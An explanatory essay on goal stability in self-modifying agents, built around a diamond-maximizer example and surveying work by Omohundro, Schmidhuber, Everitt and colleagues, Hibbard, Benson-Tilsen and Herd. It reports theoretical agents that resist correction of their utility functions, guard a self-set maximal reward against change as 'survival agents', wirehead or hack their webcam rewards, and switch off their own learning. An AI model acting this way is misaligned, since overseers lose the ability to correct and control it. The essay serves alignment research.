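# What goal stability requires of every part of a self-modifying agent

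## How a fixed goal can lead to changed behaviour

A self-modifying agent is a system, usually a computer program, that can change its own code, weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), memory, tools or procedures. Any such change is a self-modification. The agent's successor is either the agent as it exists after the change or a new agent that it builds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, says there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goal and keeping your own goal the same over time.

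Research on goal stability examines whether a self-modifying agent still pursues its original goal after many changes. An agent's goal is what its choices aim to bring about. In formal models, the goal is written as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The obvious way for an agent to lose its goal is to overwrite this rule. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent might corrupt its reward function on purpose, if the change would earn it more reward, or by accident, as a side effect of trying to improve itself. But an agent can also leave the rule unchanged and still end up doing something else. Goal drift is a change over time in what the agent actually pursues, whether or not its stated goal changes.

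### The diamond agent and its four parts

The usual example is an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses diamond because people can define it exactly. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The entry lists the problem as unsolved because no one can yet write a program that would reliably fill the world with diamond, even given a computer larger than physics allows. This goal doesn't require anyone to settle what is beautiful or fair, so the complexity of human values can't be the whole reason goals are hard to give to machines.

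The agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σₛ P(s | a) × U(φ(s))

Here *s* runs over the states of the world that the agent can describe, and P(s | a) is the probability it gives to state *s* if it takes action *a*. The function φ is the reading of the goal, the mapping that says which states in the agent's description count as the things the goal names. For the diamond agent, φ(s) is the amount of diamond in state *s*, and U just returns that amount. Four parts of the agent are at work in the formula:

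- The goal is U.
- The representation is the set of concepts and variables in which the agent describes the world, also called its ontology. It supplies the states *s*, and φ ties them to the goal.
- The planner searches for actions and picks one. It does the maximising.
- The standard of understanding is the test by which the agent decides that it understands something well enough to act on it, including a change to itself. It settles which of the probabilities P the agent relies on.

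Suppose the agent can either dig a mine, which yields 10 diamonds now, or build a factory, which yields 100 synthetic diamonds later. Synthetic diamonds have the same carbon lattice as mined ones, so they count in full. If both forecasts are certain, the mine scores 10 and the factory 100, so the agent builds the factory.

### Changing one part at a time

The agent's behaviour can also change when U stays the same but the reading changes. Suppose the agent reorganises its world model to save memory, and the new model sorts stones by origin, with mined gems in one category and factory products in another. φ now finds diamond only in the first category, so the factory's score falls from 100 to 0 and the agent digs the mine. Someone who inspected the goal would not detect the change, because its text is the same.

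The agent needs no revolution in physics to get into this trouble. *Ontology identification*, a companion article to the Arbital entry, expects a change in the most efficient way to represent diamonds to cause it much earlier than any discovery about what diamonds are made of. (The extreme case is an ontological crisis, the situation of an agent whose goal uses concepts that its new representation no longer contains.)

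In a forum comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a post from his debate with Hanson on self-improving AI, Mitchell Porter split an agent into a part that scores possible worlds and a part that tries to reach the high-scoring ones. He wrote that the goal can change in two ways: its formula can change, or its interpretation (how the formula maps onto states of the world) can. He thought both changes would look bad to the agent beforehand, so preventing them would be an elementary subgoal. His list is right about what changes the goal, but it leaves out the planner and the standard of understanding, and changes to either can alter what the goal brings about.

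A change to the planner can also change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent has the correct φ again but installs a faster planner that looks only one step ahead. One step after the agent decides to build the factory, the factory is unfinished and has produced no diamonds, whereas one step of digging in the mine produces 10. The agent therefore digs, even though it still wants diamonds and counts them correctly. It will keep choosing to dig as long as the mine still has diamonds, because the factory's output is always more than one step away.

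*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) isolates this kind of change in a mathematical model. At each step, the agent outputs an action in the world and the name of the policy (the rule that turns its history into its next choice) that it will run at the following step. The paper assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function are "modification-independent". If two histories contain the same actions in the world and the same observations, the agent assigns them the same utility and draws the same beliefs from them, whichever policies it installed along the way. Self-modification can therefore change only how the agent chooses, not its utility function or beliefs. Such changes can still do a lot of damage if the agent is boundedly rational, meaning that it has limited computation or knowledge and so sometimes chooses wrongly. Its errors can compound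 over successive rewrites.

A planner can change how it makes choices as well as how capable it is. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2023) describes an agent that keeps its goal but adopts a different decision theory, a rule for what makes one choice better than another. The agent's behaviour can then change greatly. Benson-Tilsen compares this to code that calls a function. If someone rewrites the function, the calling code behaves differently even though nobody has edited it.

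A flawed standard of understanding can change the agent's behaviour in another way. Suppose the agent has its correct reading and far-sighted planner back, but the factory depends on a process that it has only partly worked out. The factory would yield 100 diamonds if the process worked and nothing if it failed. The agent is 95% sure that it understands the process, but the true chance of success is 5%, so it expects 0.95 × 100 = 95 diamonds when it should expect 5. It therefore builds the factory, although an agent with sound judgement would dig at the mine for the 10 diamonds available there. A stronger planner doesn't solve the problem, because comparing more options gives it more chances to pick one that the agent overrates. *Embedded Agency* describes this general effect, known as the optimizer's curse, in which someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment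 because overestimated options tend to rank highest.

The stakes are higher when an agent rewrites its own planner than in the factory example. A commenter on the same Yudkowsky post described an agent whose model wrongly predicts that a self-change will be an improvement, and the change leaves it in a state from which it can't recover. The failed rewrite may have broken the part of the agent that would have noticed the failure, whereas an agent whose factory fails can at least see the empty stockroom and think again.

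These examples assume that goal and representation can be cleanly separated, which some theorists doubt. *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values* (2022), an earlier essay by Benson-Tilsen, points out that the set of possible worlds a utility function can score, its domain, depends on the agent's language. When the language changes, there may be more than one way to translate the old values into it. *Locating values in the space of possibilities*, a philosophy paper, examines how far caring about things can be separated, even in principle, from the way an agent divides up the possibilities. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) goes further and builds a model in which goal and representation arise together, with the agent's states defined as classes of experience that are equivalent with respect to its goal. The description "the goal stayed fixed and the reading changed"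 would not apply to such an agent. The four-part model is a modelling choice that is useful for locating a fault, and it fits agents that engineers build in separate modules better than agents that learn everything at once.

### Understood by the designers, understood by the agent

People sometimes say that a goal is safe to hand over because it is well understood. This could mean that the designers can say exactly what they want, or that the agent can identify, in its own representation, the states that satisfy the goal and can tell which actions lead to them.

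Designers can define diamond about as clearly as they could define any goal, but *Ontology identification* uses AIXI to show how little this guarantees. AIXI is a theoretical agent whose computing power far exceeds the size of its environment. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions produce what it senses, and favours the ones that have predicted best. One of those hypotheses might contain a model of the world that is accurate to the atom. But each hypothesis is an arbitrary program, and there is no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in an arbitrary program. So even though the designers know what they want and the agent may have all the relevant information, they still can't define the goal in terms of the agent's model. If they instead ask for something the agent can read directly, such as webcam pictures of diamonds, the agent will just arrange for its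 webcam to receive those pictures.

A gap can also open when the agent learns something its designers didn't know. Suppose designers who know chemistry but no nuclear physics build an agent to maximise diamond, and the agent later discovers neutrons. It must then decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital's definition covers this case by allowing "any number of neutrons", because whoever wrote it knew about isotopes, but the imagined designers left no answer. Their agent now understands the subject better than they do, but that doesn't tell it what they would have wanted. *Ontology identification* treats deciding such cases as partly a question of value, and compares it to deciding how much people should care about chimpanzees once they know which parts of a human mind a chimpanzee has.

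Designers fix their definition of the goal during development, but the agent's representation keeps changing, in ways the designers are unlikely to have foreseen. Each change may alter how the agent understands the goal. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent, human or artificial, may not fully understand its own goals, which makes it hard to guarantee that a successor will serve them.

### What has to stay the same

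If changes to any part can derail the agent, one possible fix is to forbid them. In *Metagoals Endowing* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel lists making part of the system unchangeable among the commonly suggested fixes, but he doubts them. If *every* part were frozen, an agent that didn't know at the start that factories make diamonds could never learn it, because it couldn't revise its representation.

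Freezing an agent's parts can also make it lose its goal entirely. *Ontology identification* describes a version of AIXI that can model the world only as indivisible classical atoms. Its utility function measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Because the real world is quantum-mechanical, the agent has to explain quantum experiments in classical terms. Its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It then tries to maximise diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation. Every part of the agent is still as its designers left it, but it no longer cares about the diamonds in front of it, and no one can say what it would do instead.

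One possible requirement is that the parts stay identical. This is easy to check, but it forbids harmless improvements and still permits the failure just described.

A better requirement is that each part keep its role. The part may change, but it must go on doing the same job for the same goal under the same reading. For the reading itself, this means that whenever an old state *s* and a new state *s′* describe the same situation, U(φ′(s′)) must equal U(φ(s)). The new planner may search differently, provided that it still ranks actions by the same sum. The new standard of understanding may use different tests, so long as the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he described the proof he wanted for a safe AI. *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010) quotes his description, in which the AI would try to maximise its goal function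 given its beliefs, and would "provably preserve this entire property (including this clause) as it self-modifies". The words in brackets extend the requirement to every later successor. A property is said to tile if an agent that has it approves only successors that have it too.

Goertzel's own proposal lets the agent replace the program that governs its actions, the predictor that forecasts results, and the searcher that looks for better programs, but not the evaluator that scores possible futures or the tester that checks each new predictor against recorded history. In terms of the diamond agent, the planner and much of the world model can change, while the goal, its interpretation and the standard of understanding stay fixed. Goertzel conjectured that such an agent would keep this architecture, provided that the evaluator works and nobody tampers with the hardware. He then conceded that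 the evaluator was now the hard part, because it would have to revise the details of the goal as the world changed while preserving its spirit, and that the spirit of a goal is very subjective.

A looser requirement allows such revisions by letting the agent make any change that its earlier self would endorse, including adopting a ruling on carbon-14 or even editing U. This is close to reflective stability, which a property has if the agent would keep it when free to remove it. But "would endorse" is ambiguous. An agent that is 95% sure a rewrite will work, when the real chance is 5%, does endorse it. If that is enough, the requirement doesn't protect against the errors that worry people. If the earlier agent must also have fully understood the change, somebody has to work out what that better-informed agent would have thought.

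### Four views

Researchers disagree about what would make an agent meet any of these requirements. Some hold that a capable agent protects its goal unaided. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this is true only if the agent foresees the effects of its self-modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Others hold that protecting the utility function is not enough, and that the representation, the planner and the standard of understanding must also stay tied to the goal. Gradualists would let goals change, but only slowly. Some would instead rely on corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for the agent, so that outside correction serves the purpose a stable goal otherwise would.

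## The view that a capable agent will protect its own goal

The argument for trusting an agent to protect its own goal is that it scores every action, including a change to its utility function, by the utility function it has now. If an agent that wants diamonds considers switching to quartz, it will forecast a future with few diamonds, which it currently scores as poor. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro concluded that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

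Omohundro set out the argument in a conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A change an agent makes to its own software affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps and a slightly altered goal does damage for the rest of the agent's existence, so the agent should deliberate carefully before it rewrites itself. His example is an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a random mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist, and would then work against what it used to want.

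The same reasoning applies to parts of the agent other than the utility function. A planner that looks only one step ahead would make the diamond agent neglect its factory. If the agent foresees this, it has the same reason to refuse the planner as to refuse a taste for quartz. Omohundro expects such an agent to study itself in detail before it changes anything, and to write its goal out explicitly even if its designers left the goal buried in a complicated algorithm. Later versions of the agent will modify themselves too, and they can only serve the present goal if they can tell what it is.

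Omohundro also argues that capable agents would come to reason this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and use up their resources for nothing. Competitors push an agent to fix whichever of these flaws they are currently exploiting. A self-improving agent can look for all its flaws in advance and remove those that are worth the resources to fix. In the limit it behaves as if it maximised expected utility, which is what the argument for goal preservation assumes.

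He allows three exceptions, which arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically. If the utility function rewards the agent for the time its stored utility function has the value zero, the agent does best by overwriting it. If the utility function takes up a lot of storage, the agent might delete parts it never expects to use. He finds the third exception, which came from Carl Shulman, more interesting. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for retribution to its utility function and show the new function to its opponents to make its threats credible. For example, an agent that values diamonds might also start to value punishing thieves, even when doing so loses it diamonds, because fewer thieves would then try to steal from it.

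In each of these cases the agent still decides by its current goal. The argument therefore shows that an agent with foresight will change its goal only when the change serves the current one, not that goals never change. This protects the goal less than it seems to, because the successor will go on punishing thieves even if the punishments no longer save any diamonds.

### The Gödel machine

Omohundro's argument gives an agent a reason to check its rewrites but no way to check them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described one in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

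The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine itself. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the ways in which the environment may respond, the initial software and the utility function. (Software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own text.) The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

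u(switch at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁)

Here u is the machine's expected utility from t₁ to the end of its life, according to its present utility function and after accounting for all the computing involved. If the searcher finds such a proof while there is still time before t₁, the machine runs the replacement. The replacement may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

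If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better replacement it would find later. Suppose the replacement it has found would bring 60 diamonds, but further search would find one that brings 80 even after accounting for the delay. The inequality is then 60 > 80, which is false, so the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that, if the axioms are consistent, switching now is worth more than waiting for any alternative the searcher would produce.

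The left-hand side, which is what the machine gets by switching, also includes the results of any later rewrites the replacement makes to itself, so a proof that the switch is useful already takes them into account. Otherwise, the machine would need one checker for its rewrites, another for changes to the checker, and so on without end. Schmidhuber describes these levels as collapsed into one.

This is the view's best answer to the problem of the agent's many parts, because a single test covers them all and nobody has to list which ones to protect. Suppose a Gödel machine has the diamond agent's goal and its axioms are true. It can't prove that a short-sighted planner is useful, because that planner would produce fewer diamonds. It also can't prove that it should adopt a world model that stops counting synthetic diamonds. Adopting a laxer standard of proof has less value now because it would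 let harmful rewrites through later. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

The test can approve some drastic changes. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where repeating one action forever, as fast as possible, earns the most reward. There the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The proofs needn't always be hard, since the machine only has to show which of the two options is worth more, not the exact value of each. If it can double the speed of one of its subroutines and will run for a long time, the change is clearly worth the few moments it takes.

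The machine has to ignore some useful rewrites because no proof of their usefulness exists, or because it can't find one in time. This limits its capability but doesn't endanger its goal, since the machine stays as it was. The axioms are a bigger worry for goal stability. In Schmidhuber's typical example, utility is the sum of the rewards the machine receives as input. To give it the diamond goal instead, someone would have to write axioms that say which states of the world contain diamonds, which is the problem of the reading again. Axioms can also be consistent but false, and the machine could validly prove from a false axiom about the environment that a harmful rewrite is useful. Any formal system is also limited in how far it can prove itself sound.

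### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues put Omohundro's argument into mathematics to find out where it fails. In their model, the agent acts at each time step and then receives a percept, everything it senses at that step. A belief function gives the probability of each possible percept, given the history so far and the latest action. A utility function gives every history a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds these numbers over all future steps, multiplying each by a discount factor γ < 1 once for every step of delay.

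Each action also selects the agent's next policy, as in the model of bounded-rational agents. Everitt and colleagues add a second version in which the agent instead chooses its next utility function, which determines its policy. The agent can make any such change at any step. They accept that this overestimates an agent's ability to modify itself, but a guarantee for an agent that can make any change also covers one that can make fewer.

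They then define three agents by how each values an action. Write h′ for the history after the action and the next percept, E for the expected value under the agent's beliefs, and V for the value of everything after that, worked out by the same rule:

- The hedonistic agent maximises E[u_next(h′) + γV(h′, π)].
- The ignorant agent maximises E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′, π)].
- The realistic agent maximises E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′, π_next)].

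The formulas differ in which utility function the agent uses to score the future and which policy's behaviour it forecasts. Here u_now is the agent's current utility function, and u_next is the one it is about to install. π is the policy it follows now, and π_next is the policy it will actually follow after the change.

Suppose the diamond agent can either keep its goal, which will result in 100 diamonds, or rewrite itself to value quartz, which will result in 2 diamonds and 1,000 pieces of quartz.

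| Agent | Scores the future by | Score if it keeps the goal | Score if it rewrites the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | 100 | 1,000 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | Its present goal, assuming that it will go on seeking diamonds | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goal, given what its successor will really do | 100 | 2 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, the best plan is to install a utility function that gives every history the top score of 1. If γ is 0.9, the highest total any agent can reach is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and this agent gets all 10 whatever happens in the world. So it has no reason to value only quartz when it can value everything equally.

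Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command to change its own utility function. It sets the function to return 1 and loses all interest in chess. All it has left to do is make sure nobody changes the function back. At worst it becomes what they call a survival agent, which cares only about surviving to enjoy its score and could be hard to stop. It might instead not mind being shut down. They see a risk of this hedonistic behaviour in agents built to maximise utility at each time step, as in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

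An ignorant agent forecasts its future behaviour from its present policy, so it provably gives the same value to any two actions that differ only in what they install. Installing a quartz goal, installing a broken planner and changing nothing are all tied. If it picks the quartz goal, it expects 100 diamonds and gets 2. Designers who treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on will typically build an ignorant agent. Such an agent might damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its own computer.

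A better world model won't necessarily fix this. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could represent self-modification correctly in its world model but still value its actions by the ignorant formula, which doesn't use that knowledge.

The realistic agent is the one that behaves as Omohundro predicted. If its first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every later policy it installs will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would choose badly after one particular percept. The model gives every percept a nonzero probability, so this flaw lowers the expected score. The agent could do better by taking the same action in the world and keeping its present policy, so it never installs the flawed successor. If a successor has a one in a thousand chance of wasting 50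 diamonds, installing it lowers the expected score by 0.05 diamonds, which is enough for a perfect maximiser to reject it.

The agent can still change its own code, as long as the new version chooses equally well. For example, it can install a program that reaches the same decisions with less computing. It could even replace its utility function with one that halves the value of every history, because the ranking of its options would stay the same. The theorem covers only the situations that actually come up, so a successor might still be set to do something terrible in circumstances that its own choices will never bring about.

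Everitt and colleagues admit it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic formula maximises the quantity they use to measure performance. The comparison between the three agents is more informative, and it counts against the claim that capability alone protects a goal. A cleverer hedonistic agent would find the bug sooner. Even a capable hedonistic or ignorant agent has no reason, by its own formula, to upgrade itself to the realistic one. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the upgrade, and the hedonistic agent already has a plan that nothing can beat. So someone has to build the agent with the right way of valuing the future from the start.

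### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

The theorem shows that a realistic agent won't replace its utility function, but the agent could still cheat. The chess agent's utility is a reward that arrives as part of its percepts, so the agent could alter the chess program to always report a high reward. Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't rule this out.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) tried to close this gap. He proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and then compute utility from the state of that model instead of from what it observes. Since nobody knows in advance what model the agent will learn, the designers describe the things they care about, and the agent matches the descriptions to structures in its model. If the goal concerns a particular person's health, the description might include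 the person's name, address and photographs.

In one of his examples, the environment contains a bit, either true or false, that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its latest guess matches the bit. It can also switch on a "delusion box", which lets it write anything into its own observations. With the box off, the agent can predict the bit on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box on, it can't see the bit and averages 0.5. The agent leaves the box off because a false observation doesn't change the bit and only makes its guesses worse.

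Hibbard says he has shown this in two examples but hasn't proved it for a broad class of agents. The agent's honesty also depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would gain nothing from continuing to observe.

An agent that won't fool itself under its present utility function might still replace that function with one that lets it fool itself. Hibbard's Proposition 4 rules this out, assuming that the discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy were strictly better, it would make a better choice at some later point, but the agent's present policy already makes the best choice at every point.

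Everitt and colleagues found a weakness in this result. It shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but other optimal policies may. They note that it holds even for ignorant agents, which see no difference between keeping their goal and dropping it. Such an agent keeps its goal only because the result assumes that it never changes without a strict gain. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues drops that assumption and covers every optimal policy.

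Hibbard noticed that his proposition seems to prove too much, since an agent that never modifies itself would seem unable to improve its predictions. He replies that the agent can't evaluate a better prediction model by looking forward, because it would have to use its existing model to do so.

Suppose the diamond agent estimates that a factory has a 5% chance of producing 100 diamonds, when the true chance is 90%, and that a mine is certain to produce 10. A new prediction model would give the correct figure and lead the agent to build the factory. But the factory is worth only 0.05 × 100 = 5 diamonds under the old model, so adopting the new one appears to reduce the expected yield from 10 diamonds to 5. The agent would therefore refuse a change that would actually gain it 80 diamonds on average (0.9 × 100 − 10). To see that the new model is better, the agent has to check which model would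 have best predicted its past record. Hibbard treats this as ordinary learning, which his framework already includes.

His reply is reasonable, but it means the view doesn't apply to every part of the agent. Judging a change by the present goal works for the utility function and the discount factor, but not for the agent's picture of the world, which a separate process updates to make predictions accurate, regardless of the goal.

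### What the theorems assume

Everitt and colleagues let the agent replace its policy or its utility function, but they hold its belief function fixed for its whole life. Like the bounded-rational model, they assume modification-independence, which they call mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if something guarantees the integrity of the agent's internals.

The model also defines self-modification narrowly. A policy is a rule that covers every possible history, so a standard learning algorithm such as Q-learning never modifies itself, however much its behaviour changes with experience. It follows the same rule throughout, and that rule specifies how to respond to what it learns. If an agent acquired new concepts through learning, that wouldn't count as a modification either, and the realistic agent would never get to accept or refuse it.

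The model also leaves out the reading of the goal. The utility function applies directly to histories of actions and percepts, so there is no φ that could go wrong. Hibbard does include something like φ, in the procedure that matches descriptions to the learned model. But that procedure is part of the utility function, and his proposition shows that the agent will keep it. The agent will keep it even if its model changes and the procedure starts to pick out the wrong thing, or nothing at all. The Gödel machine can rewrite more than either of these agents, including its axioms, but it has to justify the first rewrite from the axioms that its designers wrote.

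The theorems also apply only to an agent that can find the best of all possible policies over an unlimited future and knows exactly how each of its actions would change the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues say the next step is to study agents that have to learn how their actions affect themselves. Their proof for realistic agents doesn't cover boundedly rational ones. Hibbard cautions that a real agent may make a mistake or fail to stop others corrupting its program, and that nobody can prove how a physical machine will behave because the laws of physics aren't settled.

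Even when all the assumptions hold, the result may be unwelcome. If the designers got the utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Some designers would have the agent start with a provisional utility function and revise this function as it learns what people want. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the revision works by changing the initial function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

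Exploration raises a similar problem. An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best may never discover that its world model is wrong, so designers sometimes make it try other actions at random. Those random actions are a waste according to the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop taking them. In the factory example, it would then keep digging at the mine and never find out that the factory works.

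## The view that every part of the agent must stay tied to the goal

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent keeps its goal, but only by holding its belief function fixed and leaving out how the agent interprets its goal. Supporters of a second view think these simplifications hide most of the danger. They argue that a goal affects the world only through the agent's other parts, so the representation, the planner and the standard of understanding must stay tied to it as well. Benson-Tilsen has argued for something close to this in a series of essays since 2022.

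### What surrounds the goal

Besides the comparison with code that calls a rewritten function, Benson-Tilsen points out that the effects of a piece of code can change when someone rewrites the code that calls it. Suppose nobody touches the routine that counts diamonds, but a new planner chooses the plan that needs the least electricity and uses the diamond count only to break ties. The count would still be correct, but it would have little effect on which plan the agent chooses.

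A case where two decision theories disagree shows how a new decision theory changes what an agent does. Suppose the diamond agent has a press that can make 10 diamonds. Yesterday a manufacturer read the agent's code and predicted whether it would run the press today. She made 100 diamonds if she predicted that it wouldn't, and none if she predicted that it would, and she is almost never wrong. (This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory.) Under causal decision theory, the agent compares what its actions would bring about. The manufacturer's diamonds already exist or they don't, and the press adds 10 in either case, so the agent runs the press and almost certainly ends up with only those 10. Under evidential decision theory, the agent compares what it should expect if it takes each action. It should expect 100 diamonds if it leaves the press off, so it doesn't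 run the press.

Both agents have the same U and the same φ, and differ only in how they calculate P(s | a). Switching from the causal theory to the evidential one doesn't harm the goal here, since it yields ten times as many diamonds. But someone who knew only the agent's goal couldn't have predicted whether it would run the press. Benson-Tilsen also gives a reason to expect such changes. The machinery that turns a goal into actions strongly influences what the agent does, so any process inside the agent with its own aim can gain by altering that machinery.

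### How new understanding reaches the goal

An agent must learn a great deal before it can have large effects on the world. In his 2022 essay on novel understanding, Benson-Tilsen asked whether an agent can learn that much without acquiring new values. He used "values" loosely to mean something close to control, namely any way in which parts of a mind shape the mind, each other or the world.

Benson-Tilsen starts from the fact that understanding is only useful if the rest of the mind can act on it. Suppose one part of the diamond agent has mastered crystal growth and recommends a particular reactor. The planner hasn't, so it can't tell whether this reactor is best for making diamonds or for something else, such as running interesting experiments on crystals. The agent can check the advice by working out the subject from scratch. His example is a mind that doubts its grasp of Kirchhoff's laws,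 which govern currents and voltages in circuits, and derives them again by measuring circuits or reasoning about electrons. This takes a lot of work. There may also be several acceptable ways to understand a subject, in which case a spot check won't show which one the agent has adopted or why.

Understanding gained for one goal also helps with others. Scientists first studied radioactive materials out of curiosity and in the hope of abundant energy, and their results made nuclear weapons possible. If the diamond agent contains any process with a different aim, what the agent learns about crystals may strengthen that process too.

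The concepts the agent uses to describe the world may also change, and then it has to restate its goal in the new ones. Researchers have proposed methods for doing this, but the carbon-14 case shows why the old goal may not settle every choice.

Benson-Tilsen's remaining argument is that useful understanding always has some agency behind it. A computer simulation of a coffee cup contains knowledge about the cup, but it can't by itself help anyone pick the cup up, talk about it or learn more about it. A mind has to connect that knowledge to those abilities and extend it when new situations arise. The same applies to understanding that a programmer obtains by automated search. The harder the problem, the more the search has to discover, and the more likely it is to produce a program that can keep discovering things, which begins to look like a mind with its own aims.

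### The dilemma

These arguments lead to a dilemma, which runs as follows:

1. To have large effects, an agent must gain a lot of understanding that it doesn't yet have.
2. It can integrate this understanding into itself to a greater or lesser degree.
3. If it integrates the understanding completely, it comes to think in a new language, and its values shift as it restates them.
4. If it hardly integrates the understanding at all, some other agency must be interpreting and extending it, and the two agencies are in conflict.
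5. So an agent that learns a great deal has to accept a lot of value drift or a lot of conflict.

Benson-Tilsen calls the resulting pressure a "value drive", because an agent that keeps on creating new ideas keeps pushing on its own values.

He illustrates the fourth step with Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction that AIXI uses. It can find any understanding while its own language stays fixed. But it finds that understanding as programs the searcher doesn't understand, and one of those programs may have aims that conflict with the searcher's. The diamond agent would face the same problem if it ran such a search for the best predictor of crystal growth. It could study the winning program until it thought about crystals in the program's terms, but it would then have to work out what "diamond" means in those terms. Or it could trust the program's advice without understanding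 how the program works.

### Provisional parts and deep change

The dilemma would be less troubling if some core of the agent stayed the same while everything else changed. Benson-Tilsen doubts that any part people can currently describe will play that role. In *Provisionality*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) calls a part of a mind provisional if the mind ought to treat it as open to revision, whether or not anyone ever revises it. A part is *essentially* provisional if this remains true however much the mind corrects it. An agent's understanding of itself is an example, because the agent grows as it learns, which gives it more to understand. So when the agent tests whether it understands its own changes, what it has to understand keeps changing.

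A commenter replied that almost everything is provisional, including mathematics, which depends on its choice of axioms, and that nobody could think while keeping every doubt in mind. The practical answer is to reason as if the foundations were sound, while noting separately that they might not be. Engineers work this way, and the approach suits an agent whose foundations rarely change.

But Benson-Tilsen expects the foundations of a capable mind to change often. He calls this "deep change", meaning change in the parts that an observer would have considered fundamental. In a short note on reflective stability, he argues that a highly capable mind must have some source of knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. Deep change exposes everything in the mind to strong goal-directed forces, so no property, architecture or set of concepts lasts unless something makes it last. Anyone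 who wants a property to survive, such as the machine not killing everyone, therefore has to know what kind of thing can survive deep change. Benson-Tilsen allows for exceptions and possible escape routes.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is one example of how a property could last, since the machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. But the proof starts from axioms written in the designers' concepts, and Benson-Tilsen expects a capable mind to outgrow such concepts.

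A Bayesian reasoner looks like a counterexample, because it revises the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses as evidence comes in, but its rule for revising them never changes. Benson-Tilsen raised this case when a reader asked him to say more about deep change. He answered that the architecture people can write down isn't what really drives a mind. A program built as a Bayesian reasoner might rewrite itself until the hypotheses it was in effect weighing were no longer the ones stored under that name. He thinks the parts that people now regard as core architecture will very probably be gone fairly soon.

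The reader doubted that a very capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen partly agreed. He guessed that whatever determines a mind's final effects would eventually become stable in some important sense, and he accepted that minds face some constraints, such as not knowing what is in a cupboard without looking. He has only analogies to support his view of how fast and deep the change would be, such as the difference between human culture and the biological species that came before it. The note on reflective stability is persuasive that one must explain why a property would last, but it doesn't show that the known candidates would fail.

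### Networks that keep learning

Seth Herd, a researcher who works on aligning AI with brain-like designs, has a similar worry but doesn't assume deep change. He thinks Omohundro's argument works for an agent with a single coherent goal that it can foresee losing. But he expects developers to build agents from neural networks that keep learning after release, because these will be more useful and people will want to see what they do. A network stores its goals in the same learned representations as the rest of its knowledge, so learning can change what the goals mean even if the agent never decides to change them. Herd calls this the alignment stability problem.

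This could happen to the diamond agent even if it never had a rewrite to approve or refuse. Suppose it learned to seek diamonds during training, then spends a year sorting industrial abrasives. Its concept of diamond might gradually come to centre on hardness, so that it starts to treat other very hard crystals as diamonds. Each update improves its sorting, and none looks like a change of goal.

Herd regards a proposal by Alex Turner as the best available answer. Turner would use reward to train an agent to value diamonds across many kinds of task, so that the value is well established before the agent can protect it. The proposal fits shard theory, an account of learning in which a mind contains many learned parts, or "shards", that each steer its choices towards something. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* summarises the hopeful version, which in effect applies Omohundro's argument to each shard.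 In this version, a shard that steers towards paperclips will resist its own removal, so values should be reflectively stable by default.

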